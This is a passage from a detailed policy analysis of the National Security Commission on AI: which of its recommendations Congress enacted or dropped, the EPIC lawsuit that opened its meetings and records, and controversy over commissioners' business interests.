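The timing and the shared phrase suggest that the subcommittee worked from the commission's text. Its chair, Langevin, and its senior Republican, Stefanik, were also sympathetic, and Stefanik had put the commission into the 2018 act. But Congress had already made nearly the same change for another Pentagon technology office, the Strategic Capabilities Office, in the fiscal 2020 NDAA, and the commission cited this as a precedent. Legislators therefore already favored moving such offices closer to the top, and might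 have moved the Joint AI Center without the commission's recommendation.

### How the percentage changes with the unit

The March 2020 memo made three recommendations about how the Pentagon should organize its AI work. Congress enacted the one on the reporting line in full and the one on the steering committee in part. The third was that a three-star officer should keep running the Joint AI Center. The Senate committee included that in the report accompanying its bill, according to Schmidt and colleagues, but Stanford HAI lists no such requirement in the act.

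The commission's draft bill text for these recommendations has about seven elements. Five concern the steering committee: creating it, giving it a co-chair from the intelligence director's office, and assigning it three tasks (a technology strategy, threat assessments and advice to the Secretary). The other two are the reporting line and the officer's rank. Congress kept the three tasks and the reporting line, made the committee optional, and dropped the intelligence co-chair and the rank.

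| What one counts | Enacted | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations enacted in full | 1 | 3 | 33% |
| Recommendations enacted in full or in part | 2 | 3 | 67% |
| Elements of the draft text that survived intact | 4 | 7 | 57% |
| Elements that survived, including the optional committee | 5 | 7 | 71% |
| Pentagon AI sections in the act that match one of the three recommendations | 2 | 7 | 29% |

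The success rate ranges from 33 to 71 percent even though there is no disagreement about what the law contains. The 29 percent in the last row is instead the share of what Congress did on military AI that followed this part of the commission's advice. Press accounts often mix the two measures by counting provisions in a law and calling them recommendations. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission (2021) distinguished between them, reporting 27 provisions drawn from 25 recommendations.

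The commission's overall rate also depends on which recommendations are counted. The commission made 43 in March 2020 and 35 in July, according to Defense Daily's *National Security Commission Approves Latest AI Recommendations*. The total of 78 is slightly below the "over 80" in the September testimony, perhaps because the commission also counted classified recommendations. If 19 of the 78 became law, the rate is 24 percent. Including the 66 recommendations from October raises the total to 144 and lowers the rate to 13 percent.

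The higher figure is probably fairer. Both chambers had passed their bills by the end of July, so the October proposals could be added only during the final negotiations. But the second batch also came late. The commission approved it in July, when the House was already debating its bill. A rate for the commission's whole life is even harder to calculate, because the final report repeated many of the earlier proposals and adding up all the batches would count them twice.

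### Section 247

Congress usually lets agencies ignore commissions, but section 247 of the fiscal 2022 NDAA required the Pentagon to respond to the NSCAI. The full text is in *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247* on ETO AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

For two years, the Secretary of Defense had to report annually to the congressional defense committees on the NSCAI's recommendations about the department. He had to state whether he intended to carry out each one. If so, he had to give a timeline and a plan, and list any additional money or legal authority he needed. If he thought a recommendation was inadvisable or unworkable, he had to explain why. He also had to justify any claim that the department was already doing the same thing through a separate effort. Officials had to brief the committees at least once a year on their progress and spending.

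Section 247 was useful to Congress because officials often deflect unwelcome advice by saying that work is under way, and the section made them defend that answer. The answers would also help show which recommendations the Pentagon had been pursuing on its own, and the spending figures would show whether a new program was actually funded. But the section didn't require the Pentagon to adopt any of the recommendations, and it didn't require the reports to be published. It also left out the civilian agencies, where the commission had proposed its largest spending increases.

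Section 247 covers every recommendation the commission made about the Pentagon, so counting it could give the impression that Congress had acted on all of them. It is better to leave the section out of the count and treat it as evidence that the defense committees took the commission seriously.

### Who else wanted the same provisions

The most convincing sign of the commission's influence is copied wording. The 21-word heading of Section 1751 of the fiscal 2021 act, on hiring AI professionals, matches the heading in the commission's March 2020 draft word for word. Both texts give the Pentagon 180 days and are meant to make leaders take more responsibility for civilian hiring. Someone in Congress almost certainly started from the commission's draft, then softened it by requiring new guidance only if needed.

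The steering committee's duties also follow the draft closely. In both versions, the committee plans for "organizational change, concept and capability development" and investment in technology. The idea predated the commission. From 2014 to 2018, the Pentagon had a similar panel led by the same three officials whom the commission proposed as chairs. Robert Work, the commission's vice chair, was deputy secretary of defense when the panel began and helped run it. The commission was asking Congress to revive the panel and protect it in law from the next change of leadership.

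Congress may also have influenced the commission. Schmidt and colleagues testified that the commission had settled on its quarterly batches of recommendations "in coordination with" the House and Senate Armed Services Committees. Committee staff could have told the commission what they already planned to include or what their members would accept. A recommendation shaped this way would have a good chance of passing but would be poor evidence that the commission had changed anyone's mind.

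Several of the largest recommendations had sponsors in Congress before the commission took them up. The National AI Initiative Act built on earlier bills in both chambers, according to Inside Global Tech's *Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act Signal the Importance of AI* (2021). Senator Heinrich introduced the Senate bill in May 2019, almost a year before the commission made its first specific recommendations. The commission supported the legislation and may have helped get it into the NDAA, but did not originate it.

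The commission had drafted text for the legislation on a task force for a shared computing resource, but Stanford HAI also credits itself with "a leading role" in shaping that legislation.

The CHIPS Act subsidies involved more money than anything else in the table, and the commission's influence on them is hard to isolate. Senators John Cornyn and Mark Warner introduced the CHIPS for America Act in June 2020, and a House version appeared around the same time. The commission endorsed the legislation in its July recommendations. By September, both chambers had added parts of it to their defense bills, and the commission was urging Congress to fund the subsidies in full.

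The fiscal 2021 NDAA authorized incentives for domestic chip manufacturing but did not fund them. In its final report, the commission suggested "perhaps $35 billion" for domestic manufacturing. Congress provided $39 billion for manufacturing incentives in August 2022, as part of a $52.7 billion package. By then, a worldwide chip shortage had shut down car factories, and chip companies had lobbied heavily for the money. The commission gave legislators a national security argument and a figure close to the final one. But the bill also had bipartisan sponsors and a powerful industry behind it, and given the shortage, it might well have passed without the commission's help.

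The evidence for other apparent successes is weaker. Section 234 of the fiscal 2021 act, on using AI to improve the Pentagon's management, resembles the commission's July advice about modernizing administrative work. But the Senate committee's June bill, reproduced by BillSponsor, already had a section with the same title. Rigler also told The Batch that the State Department had formed a cyberspace bureau in January 2021 in response to the commission's concerns. The department had told Congress of its plan for the bureau in June 2019, before the commission had issued any findings.

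Congress has also continued to legislate on AI without the commission. Kraus (2026) observes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most federal AI legislation enacted since late 2022 has been part of the annual defense bill. Basumallik and colleagues count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 act, which Congress passed four years after the NSCAI closed. The commission may have helped teach the defense committees to write such provisions. But the committees would probably have put much AI policy into the fiscal 2021 and 2022 acts anyway, and the case for the commission's influence is strongest for narrow Pentagon measures that retain its wording, such as the hiring guidance.

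## What Congress left unenacted, and why

Congress was much less receptive to the commission's large civilian proposals than to its narrow Pentagon ones. The table lists the main proposals that failed or that Congress replaced with something weaker. The costs are what the commission called initial estimates, taken from the *Funding Recommendation Table* in an appendix to NSCAI's final report.

| Proposal | Commission's price | How far it got | Nearest substitute |
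|---|---|---|---|
| Technology Competitiveness Council | $2 million a year | House bill and NDAA amendment, 2022 | None with the same authority |
| Digital Service Academy | $40 million to start | Hearing and study, 2021 | Pentagon scholarships and a civilian fellowship |
| Civilian digital reserve corps | $16 million a year | Passed the House in the fiscal 2023 NDAA | Full-time technology fellowships |
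| National Technology Foundation | $1 billion, rising to $20 billion a year | Congress chose a different design | Technology directorate at the National Science Foundation |
| Second National Defense Education Act | $8.2 billion, once | No comparable package passed | Smaller education programs |
| Green cards for science and technology graduates | None given | A version passed the House, 2022 | Faster visa processing under a 2023 executive order |
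| Nondefense AI research | $2 billion, rising to $32 billion a year | Far below target | None |
| Civil liberties task force and independent testing | $1.2 million a year for testing | No law | White House rules for agencies |

### The White House council

The Technology Competitiveness Council would have cost little and had sponsors in both chambers. NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* (2021) included draft text giving seats to several cabinet secretaries, the US Trade Representative and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Senators Michael Bennet and Ben Sasse wrote provisions for such a council and for a national technology strategy, according to a summary from Senator Mark Warner's office.

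Representative Don Bacon and three colleagues from both parties introduced a bill to create the council in June 2022, eight months after the commission closed. Albon (2022) reported that the bill responded to the commission's final report and gave the council one year to write its strategy. AIP's *Technology Competitiveness Council* (2022) lists no action on the bill after its introduction. Bacon also drafted an amendment to add the council to the fiscal 2023 NDAA (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 117-54*), but the final act did not create it.

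In June 2023, Bennet, Warner and Senator Todd Young proposed a smaller measure, an Office of Global Competition Analysis that would compare American technology with that of other countries, MeriTalk reported. The office would have informed policymakers without giving anyone authority over the departments. The commission's former executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, endorsed the bill, according to The Washington Times (2023). ITIF (2024), a Washington technology think tank, complained that nobody in the White House was specifically responsible for competitiveness. The bill died when that Congress ended in January 2025.

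ITIF addressed its own proposal for a council to the administration. A President can set up a White House council without legislation and ignore one that Congress forces on him. Congress may therefore have seen little point in passing the bill unless the President wanted the council.

### The academy and the reserve corps

The commission wanted a degree-granting university modeled on the five military academies. Its graduates would work as civilians throughout the government. Legislators were interested. Much of a joint hearing of two House subcommittees in March 2021 concerned the technology workforce and the academy, according to Federal Budget IQ. That May, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who chaired the Senate Armed Services personnel subcommittee, suggested a similar school, according to Nextgov's *What agency tech leaders think about a U.S. Digital Service Academy* (2021). She then asked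 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, to study the idea.

GAO's *Digital Services* (2021) summarizes a discussion among federal technology officials and outside experts. They thought an academy could help, but many of the problems they described would remain after the students graduated. Agencies at their staffing limits couldn't hire graduates. One participant said it took nine months on average to bring someone on board. One agency had hired AI staff before it had equipment and projects for them, and most of the staff left. Participants suggested that master's students might suit agencies better than undergraduates.

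NSCAI's *Technical Talent in Government* named the lack of meaningful work with modern tools as the biggest obstacle to recruiting, ahead of pay. An academy would not have fixed that, so there was a reasonable case for reforming agencies first.

Congress did not create the proposed university, but it used the name for a scholarship program. The fiscal 2023 NDAA created the Department of Defense Cyber and Digital Service Academy, which gives scholarships to students at existing universities who agree to work for the department. On the civilian side, the General Services Administration (GSA) runs a two-year fellowship called the U.S. Digital Corps. GSA reported that 95 percent of the first graduating class planned to stay in the civil service. The fellowship hires people who already have skills, so it does less than an academy would to increase the supply of trained people.

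The reserve corps came closer to becoming law. The commission proposed that private-sector technologists work for the government at least 38 days a year, much as military reservists do. Representatives Tony Gonzales and Robin Kelly introduced a bill in July 2021. Under a later version, the General Services Administration would employ the reservists and lend them to other agencies, and the Labor Department would write rules to protect their regular jobs, according to Kelly's office.

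The House included the National Digital Reserve Corps in its fiscal 2023 NDAA, but the final act omitted it, as Nextgov's *Lawmakers Propose a Federal Reserve Corps for Digital Talent* (2023) reported. Congress Docket's *National Digital Reserve Corps Act* (2023) shows that the sponsors introduced a new bill in 2023, which went to the Armed Services and Oversight committees in June and no further. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced a U.S. Tech Force that recruits technologists for full-time, two-year terms, whereas the reserve was meant to reach people who would not leave the private sector.

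### The National Technology Foundation

NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021) proposed an independent agency alongside the National Science Foundation (NSF). NSF mostly funds basic science, while the new agency would turn scientific results into working technology in eight fields, including AI, biotechnology and energy. It would accept more risk than NSF, and part of it would copy the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), where program managers choose projects with considerable independence.

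Congress already had another design, a technology directorate inside NSF that Senators Chuck Schumer and Todd Young had proposed in May 2020. NSF opened a Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships in March 2022, and the CHIPS and Science Act established it in law that August. The directorate does much of what the commission wanted, such as applied research and help with commercialization. But Congress authorized only about $20 billion for it over five years, while the commission had wanted $20 billion a year by fiscal 2026. Since the Senate proposal predated the commission's final report, the directorate is at best a partial success for the commission.

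### Research spending

Of the commission's targets, the one for spending was missed by the widest margin. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), a White House budget document, lists AI research spending by agency. The nondefense figures below are its totals minus spending by the Defense Department and DARPA.

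| Fiscal year | Commission's target | Nondefense AI research | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $8 billion | $3.1 billion (actual) | 39% |
| 2025 | $16 billion | $3.3 billion (estimate) | 21% |
| 2026 | $32 billion | $2.2 billion (requested) | 7% |

The last row shows the President's request, and the National Science and Technology Council says agencies tend to spend more than they request in high-priority areas. If Congress kept spending at the 2025 level, the total would still be only about a tenth of the target.

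Funding for nondefense AI research roughly tripled from fiscal 2020, when the commission put it at about $1 billion, to 2025, though agencies may have changed what they count as AI. That was far short of doubling every year. The administration's 2026 request would cut AI research at NSF from about $890 million to $517 million, and at the National Institutes of Health from $1.26 billion to $748 million.

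The commission also wanted the government to spend at least 1 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) on research of all kinds. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026) puts the 2026 request at $181.4 billion, or roughly 0.6 percent of GDP.

The target was always improbable, since Congress would have had to add $16 billion in the final year alone. A lower target might have been easier to defend in annual appropriations, although the commission may have chosen a high number to make a smaller increase look reasonable.

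### Education and immigration

Congress has not passed the commission's proposed sequel to the 1958 National Defense Education Act, which became law a year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. It has considered smaller education bills. The House Science Committee approved an NSF AI education bill in September 2024, according to Axios (2024). Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the committee again approved bills in June 2026, to expand AI training at NSF and support AI literacy in schools. These bills would build on existing programs and do not include the one-time $8.2 billion the commission proposed.

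In February 2022, the House passed the America COMPETES Act, which included a provision similar to the commission's main immigration proposal. It would have exempted people with doctorates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics from the yearly limits on green cards. The Senate's competing bill had no such provision. Senator Chuck Grassley, the senior Republican on the Judiciary Committee, opposed adding immigration to the combined bill, and Congress left the exemption out of the CHIPS and Science Act.

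In an October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden told agencies to speed up visas for AI experts, but a President cannot raise the green card limits, which Congress sets by statute. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That September he imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, which many technology companies use to hire foreign specialists.

### Civil liberties

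Congress did not enact the proposals for a task force on government AI or an independent testing center for national security systems that could affect people in the United States. Davis Wright Tremaine reported that the commission's chair had argued to Congress that the country needed to offer a "democratic model" of AI, but Congress put far less effort into these protections than into spending on chips.

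The White House adopted by executive policy part of what Congress did not enact. In March 2024 the Biden administration required agencies to assess the effects of AI systems that could endanger rights or safety. The Trump administration replaced those rules in April 2025 but kept assessments for "high-impact" systems. Neither set of rules covers national security systems, for which Biden issued a separate framework in October 2024. A later administration can withdraw such rules without congressional approval.

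The commission had also wanted a stronger Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews counterterrorism programs. In January 2025, President Trump removed three of its members, leaving it without a quorum.

### The National AI Research Resource

The shared computing resource for researchers has the longest legislative history of any of these proposals. It now exists, but Congress has not made it permanent.

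In January 2023, a task force that Congress had created in the fiscal 2021 NDAA recommended a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) to give academics, students and small businesses access to computers, data and training. It would cost $2.6 billion over six years. That July, Senator Martin Heinrich and Representative Anna Eshoo, with colleagues from both parties, introduced the CREATE AI Act to establish the NAIRR.

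The executive branch moved faster than Congress. In an October 2023 order, Biden told NSF to start a pilot, which it launched in January 2024. Companies including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft took part, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026). The House Science Committee approved the CREATE AI Act in September 2024, but the bill expired with that Congress.

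Representatives Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer reintroduced the CREATE AI Act, which would establish the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), in March 2025. The Computing Research Association's *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025) warned that the Trump administration posed new difficulties for the bill. But the administration supported the resource, and the NAIRR pilot survived the repeal of the executive order that had started it. In 2025 NSF invited bids for a center to run a lasting program.

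On September 1, 2026, NSF announced that the San Diego Supercomputer Center would lead it, with $35 million over five years (Bruch 2026). The center will coordinate the organizations that supply computing and data, run the website researchers use to access them, and train users. By then the pilot had supported over 800 research projects with more than 25 private partners, according to NSF.

The award works out to $7 million a year, and the task force wanted more than $400 million a year. The two amounts aren't directly comparable, because the award pays for operations, while other agencies and companies supply much of the computing. But a program that depends on contributions from large companies closes only part of the gap between those companies and academic researchers.

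The CREATE AI Act would write the National AI Research Resource into law, so its survival would no longer depend on an agency's decision to continue it. Senators reintroduced their version on April 29, 2026, according to ASME's *Senate Reintroduces Bipartisan CREATE AI Act to Codify National AI Research Resource*. LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) records a 29–0 vote for the House bill in the Science Committee on June 25. Obernolte told the committee that without such a resource, advanced AI research might happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies.

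Obernolte was also pursuing the research resource through a broader bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which he had drafted with Representative Lori Trahan. It would combine the resource with safety rules for advanced models and federal preemption of many state AI laws. Preemption would prevent states from enforcing those laws, and is far more contentious than computing for universities. A broad AI bill could get the resource enacted or delay it for years. In mid-September, St. George (2026) reported in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* that Congress was not expected to vote on AI regulation soon. If the CREATE AI Act doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it a third time.

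### Which explanations fit

Cost is a good explanation for why Congress did not enact the most expensive proposals. Federal Budget IQ called the whole package of more than $170 billion "aspirational" and thought budget limits would keep Congress from approving it. But Congress spent $52.7 billion on semiconductors and did not create a council that would have cost $2 million a year. The starting prices understate some commitments, since an academy that opens with $40 million needs money every year after that. Even so, cost cannot explain why Congress did not create the council or the testing center.

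Most of these proposals also needed the approval of committees other than Armed Services. Gonzales's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 117–54* would have added a chapter on the reserve corps to the laws governing federal employees, and Bacon's would have changed a 1976 act on science policy. Both fit awkwardly in a defense bill. Involving a second committee gives more people a chance to object, but it does not rule a proposal out. The fiscal 2021 NDAA had included the National AI Initiative Act and the authorization for chip subsidies, which were also civilian measures.

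The public record contains little about such objections, as the reserve corps shows. Gonzales told Federal News Network that the proposal passed the House in a bill with over 800 amendments. It was then dropped in negotiations with the Senate, which are largely private. A Senate committee may have objected, negotiators may have doubted that the program would work, or nobody may have cared enough to keep it.

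The evidence on immigration is clearer. The green card exemption failed in a competitiveness bill, where science and education provisions belonged, and a senior senator openly opposed it. So the problem was immigration politics, and the exemption's poor fit with a defense bill can't have been decisive. Immigration politics doesn't explain why Congress didn't enact the academy or the council.

The large proposals generally still had sponsors after the commission closed. Legislators introduced the council bill, the second reserve corps bill and every version of the CREATE AI Act after that date. But the proposals no longer had a full-time staff to revise the text and keep pressing committees, and sponsors with many other bills may not have made up for that loss. The civil liberties task force and a second education act show less sign of sustained sponsorship, though it is hard to say whether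 they failed because nobody championed them or whether potential champions stayed away because they expected them to fail.

The five explanations fit the CREATE AI Act least well. The bill has sponsors from both parties in both chambers, falls squarely within the House Science Committee's jurisdiction, does not touch immigration and does not depend on the NDAA. The full $2.6 billion version is expensive, but Congress could authorize the resource and fund it modestly. Perhaps the bill has stalled because NSF is already running the program, which makes a law less urgent. Congressional leaders may also be saving the bill, which is popular, for a larger AI deal, or may not have found time for it. All of these conditions were present in 2026, so the bill's history cannot show which mattered most.

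## What the lawsuit and released records showed about the NSCAI

The NSCAI was still meeting in private when it wrote bill text that Congress copied into the fiscal 2021 defense act. The privacy group EPIC sued for access, and a federal judge ruled in December 2019 that the commission had to release records on request and in June 2020 that it had to open its meetings. By the second ruling, the commission had issued 43 of the 78 recommendations it made before both chambers passed their versions of the act.

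### From a letter to a lawsuit

EPIC wrote to the commissioners on February 7, 2019, a month before their first full meeting, asking them to hold public hearings and to issue no reports until the public could take part. On February 22 it requested the commission's records from the Defense Department, which funded the commission but did not run it. The department acknowledged the request, declined to speed it up and had released nothing by September. On September 11 EPIC asked the commission itself for its records and for access to its meetings. The commission confirmed receipt the next day but sent nothing, and EPIC sued on September 27.

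EPIC's *Complaint for Injunctive, Mandamus, and Declaratory Relief* (2019) lists full meetings on March 11, May 20 and July 11. The commission announced each one only afterwards, in a press release. Including working group sessions, it had held at least 13 meetings and received more than 100 briefings in six months, without publishing an agenda or minutes. Its first report to Congress was more than five months late and four pages long. EPIC found only one invitation to contribute, an article on the national security website *War on the Rocks* in which Schmidt and Work asked for essays on five set topics.

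This account, including the phrase "almost entirely in secret," which the judge later quoted, comes from EPIC, the plaintiff. But the government confirmed the dates of those three meetings in its formal answer. In April 2020, EPIC wrote that the commission had held over 200 secret meetings with technology firms, defense contractors and others. That number presumably includes staff conversations, so it shouldn't be compared with the 13.

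In October 2019, Trevor McFadden, a federal district judge in Washington, declined to order faster processing of EPIC's requests because EPIC had not shown that waiting would cause it irreparable harm. The hearing revealed that the commission had no system for handling FOIA requests and that EPIC's was the first it had received. The government argued that FOIA did not apply to the commission.

### Why FOIA applied

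FOIA covers only an "agency." McFadden (2019), in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, held on December 3 that the commission was one. He got there by reading three provisions together:

1. FOIA's definition of an agency includes any "establishment in the executive branch."
2. Section 1051 of the 2018 act created the commission "in the executive branch" and classed it as an "independent establishment" under section 104 of title 5, the part of federal law on government organization.
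3. Section 104 defines an independent establishment as an establishment in the executive branch.

An appeals court had reasoned the same way about a nuclear safety board in 1990. McFadden found further support elsewhere in the 2018 act, where Congress created the Solarium and expressly exempted it from FOIA. Congress evidently knew how to write such an exemption but had not written one for the NSCAI.

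The government didn't directly answer these points about the text. It relied on a test from a 1971 case, *Soucie v. David*, under which a body is an agency only if it has "substantial independent authority." The NSCAI could only give advice. The government argued that courts should use this test whenever applying FOIA might upset the constitutional separation of powers, and that it might do so here because congressional committee leaders had appointed 12 of the 15 commissioners.

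McFadden replied that judges may interpret a law to avoid a constitutional problem only if its wording is ambiguous, and that this law's wording was not. Courts had mostly used the 1971 test to protect the President's closest advisers from disclosure. The commission was not in the White House, and the government had stressed that the President "exerts no control" over it. The government also had not explained why Congress couldn't impose disclosure rules on a body it had created.

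He added that the commission would pass the 1971 test anyway, because it investigated, evaluated and made recommendations. Six months later he withdrew that conclusion, and his second ruling depended on the withdrawal.

### Why FACA applied as well

EPIC could use FOIA to get existing documents, but it needed FACA to attend future meetings. FACA covers commissions that Congress establishes to advise the President or federal agencies, unless all their members are full-time or permanent part-time federal employees. In his second opinion in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, issued by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia on June 1, 2020, McFadden held that the NSCAI fit this definition "like a glove."

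Congress had exempted the Solarium from FACA too. McFadden also noted that Congress again did not exempt the NSCAI in the fiscal 2020 NDAA, which extended the commission's life by a year and exempted a different advisory board. This is weaker evidence, because the act became law less than three weeks after the FOIA ruling and legislators may not have been thinking about the NSCAI's meetings.

The government's main objection was that an agency cannot also be an advisory committee. Judges in the same district had said so in several cases since 1973, and Justice Department lawyers had agreed in 1988. McFadden did not follow those opinions because they concerned a narrower definition of an agency than FOIA's. That definition comes from the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make rules and decisions, and it covers bodies with substantial independent authority. FOIA's definition,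 which Congress widened in 1974, also includes some bodies that lack such authority.

On closer review, the judge found that the NSCAI could neither make binding decisions nor compel testimony. He withdrew his earlier remark about the 1971 test and held that the commission was an agency under FOIA only. EPIC therefore lost its claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, but it could still get a writ of mandamus, a court order requiring officials to perform a legal duty.

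The government also argued that the two laws clash. FOIA lets agencies withhold internal deliberations, while FACA is meant to let the public see how advisers reach their advice. McFadden answered that FACA's clause on records incorporates FOIA's exemptions. He called the duties complementary, since FOIA covers existing documents and FACA covers future meetings. Complying with both might be a burden, but prosecutors already cope with several overlapping disclosure rules.

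As a fallback, the government argued that the commissioners were permanent part-time employees. McFadden found that they were neither permanent nor part-time. The statute called the commission a temporary organization and limited its members' terms to the life of the commission. The members had other jobs, and the full commission met only about every other month. He suggested that the government could easily avoid FACA if private citizens on a short-lived panel counted as permanent staff.

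The FOIA ruling looks secure because the statute's wording is plain. The FACA ruling is easier to dispute because it departs from what several judges had said, though none had considered a body like the NSCAI. Neither ruling binds other courts, and the parties settled before an appeals court had reviewed either.

### What became public, and when

The commission sent EPIC 14 batches of records, starting with 105 pages in January 2020 and continuing about once a month until February 2021. According to a letter from the NSCAI, staff reviewed 995 pages in April 2020 and released 439. Much of the rest consisted of duplicates or needed a response from other agencies.

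After the June ruling, the commission had to announce its meetings in advance, open them to the public and make its papers available. Levine (2020), in *Increasing Transparency at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, expected the public to have "a clearer window" into the commission's final year. According to EPIC, the commission held a series of public meetings before it approved its final report in March 2021.

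But by June 1, 2020, the commission had already held at least five full meetings in private, published its interim report and sent Congress its first 43 recommendations. These included the three with the best evidence of influence on the law: the Pentagon hiring text, the steering committee and the new reporting line for the Joint AI Center. The public had no chance to watch the commission develop them.

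The July and October batches and the final report came under the new rules, but the public may still have seen only part of the process. The commission's working groups prepared its proposals, and federal regulations generally let subcommittees meet in private if they report to the full committee. In Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021), EPIC's side took credit for opening "key meetings" rather than all meetings.

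It is also hard to show that openness changed the commission's advice. EPIC submitted comments asking for binding limits on government AI, but the final report left those limits out. The report did include other safeguards, but the commission might have included them without that openness.

On July 6, 2021, when the commission had less than three months left, the parties asked the court to dismiss the case, and it did so the next day. EPIC says the settlement resolved its claim for attorney's fees.

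### What the commission released

Many of the documents are routine, such as agendas, status memos and staff emails, but a few show what the commission was reading. One email exchange concerns a footnote in the interim report that sharply criticized the European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation. The commission blacked out the senders' names, so readers can't tell who was responsible for the criticism. Other records show that the commission knew of EPIC's proposals for making AI systems transparent and accountable. The interim report did not endorse them and instead called for greater "government access to data on Americans," as EPIC pointed out.

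The commission also received outside advice. A presentation on AI in the workplace favored automated tools for screening job applicants and described "sociometers," wearable devices that let software measure how much employees talk face to face. According to a briefing on best practices, panels created after a disaster find it easier to get reforms adopted. EPIC noted that this briefing had no recommendations on transparency or public participation. Neither document shows what the commissioners thought of the advice.

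An NSCAI index of redactions lists a 50-page draft of an AI strategy report from the think tank CNAS, dated September 2019. The commission withheld the entire draft, saying it was confidential commercial information. CNAS later published the finished report, so the public probably lost little. But the entry shows that the commission had CNAS's draft proposals while developing its own, which makes it harder to trace the origin of a given idea.

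### The slides on Chinese surveillance

EPIC criticized NSCAI's slide deck *Chinese Tech Landscape Overview* (2019) more sharply than any other released record. It highlighted the deck's description of mass surveillance as a "killer application" for AI and its claim that "having streets carpeted with cameras is good infrastructure for smart cities."

Both lines are in the slides, but as part of an account of how Chinese companies grow. Police forces and cities buy facial recognition systems, which covers the cost of development and lets the companies sell the technology more cheaply for office entry, payments and export. The companies may also benefit from data that a private firm would struggle to collect. The slides mention a national database that reportedly holds over a billion faces, and a police collection of 40 million DNA samples. The line about cameras introduces Alibaba's traffic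 system in Hangzhou, which was said to have cut travel times by 15.3 percent.

None of the surveillance slides proposes that the United States do the same, though EPIC's selection makes the document sound more like a recommendation than it is. The unnamed author treats surveillance mostly as a business advantage and gives little attention to the people being watched. One slide describes how China's "social credit" schemes for rating citizens could become "draconian," for instance if officials combined government and company data or scored people on predicted behavior. But on other slides, the author argues that Western reporters had confused a court blacklist with an Alibaba loyalty program, and that local experiments in rating citizens had so far had no serious consequences.

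The slides appear to come from Google or a former employee. They contain "go/" links, shortcuts that Google employees use on the company's internal network. One slide includes a warning that users of an Indian payments app can do many things that "never touch Google." Another includes a concern that "we" will be left out of discussions about AI norms while Apple, Amazon, Alibaba and Microsoft take part. If that reading is right, the commission was briefing itself on China with material written from the viewpoint of its chair's former company.

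The commissioners may not have accepted it. The same slides call for the United States and China to cooperate on AI norms, while the final report was mainly about competing with China.

### Members' business interests

Besides Schmidt, the commission included Safra Catz, the chief executive of Oracle; Andy Jassy, who then ran Amazon's cloud business; Eric Horvitz of Microsoft; and Andrew Moore of Google. EPIC objected that such companies regularly compete for defense contracts and stood to gain from the commission's advice. During the commission's first year, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle were in a dispute over a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon canceled the contract in 2021 and gave Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle shares of its replacement in 2022.

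Congress and the administration knew where these commissioners worked when they appointed them. In 2018 much of the country's expertise in building large AI systems was inside a few companies, and a commission without their executives would have known less. The objection to commissioners' outside interests is stronger for interests the public could not see.

In October 2020 EPIC narrowed its request to focus on commissioners' financial disclosures and the emails of Schmidt and the four executives. The records it received showed that Schmidt's ethics form was 38 pages long. According to EPIC, such forms are usually a dozen pages at most. The length alone means little, because a billionaire has many holdings to list. EPIC also pointed to an *American Prospect* article on Schmidt's role in Rebellion Defense, a startup that marketed AI systems to the Defense Department.

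The fullest criticism came from CNBC a year after the commission closed. *How Google's former CEO Eric Schmidt helped write A.I. laws in Washington* (Javers, 2022) reported that Schmidt had held investments in AI startups without telling the public. His biography on the commission's website described his work at Google and his philanthropy but not these investments. People close to Schmidt said he had disclosed them in a confidential filing to the government. According to a copy of the story on Newsio, his spokesperson told CNBC that he had followed all the rules.

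Both accounts can be true. Federal law bars officials, including those who serve only occasionally, from working on a "particular matter" that affects their own finances. Broad policy advice usually doesn't count as a particular matter unless it focuses on specific companies or a narrow industry. Officials who serve occasionally also generally file confidential financial disclosures, which ethics officers review. A commissioner could therefore comply fully with the law without readers of the final report knowing what he owned.

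The Tech Transparency Project, a nonprofit critical of large technology companies, also used FOIA to obtain emails from September 2019. In them, an employee of Schmidt's private venture Schmidt Futures asked the commission's staff to suggest people in AI whom Schmidt could meet "in a personal capacity" on a trip to China. The emails don't show whom the staff suggested, but the request still blurred the line between his public and private roles. The group also found, as Quartz reported, that Schmidt's foundation had put $17 million in 2019 into a fund that supplied money to a Chinese private equity firm with AI companies in its portfolio. In November 2019, the commission's interim report described AI as inseparable from strategic competition with China.

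Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* raises the concern that Schmidt could use his influence over America's Frontier Fund, a proposed investment fund, to steer public money to startups he had invested in. It also cites a 2016 *Wall Street Journal* report that nearly half the trustees of In-Q-Tel, the investment firm that commissioner Chris Darby ran, had financial ties to companies it backed.

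None of this shows that a commissioner changed a recommendation for profit. Schmidt may have both invested in AI and urged the government to buy it because he thought it was important. But the commission asked for billions of dollars for AI, and readers would have judged its advice better if they had known which members stood to benefit.

### The case for private deliberation

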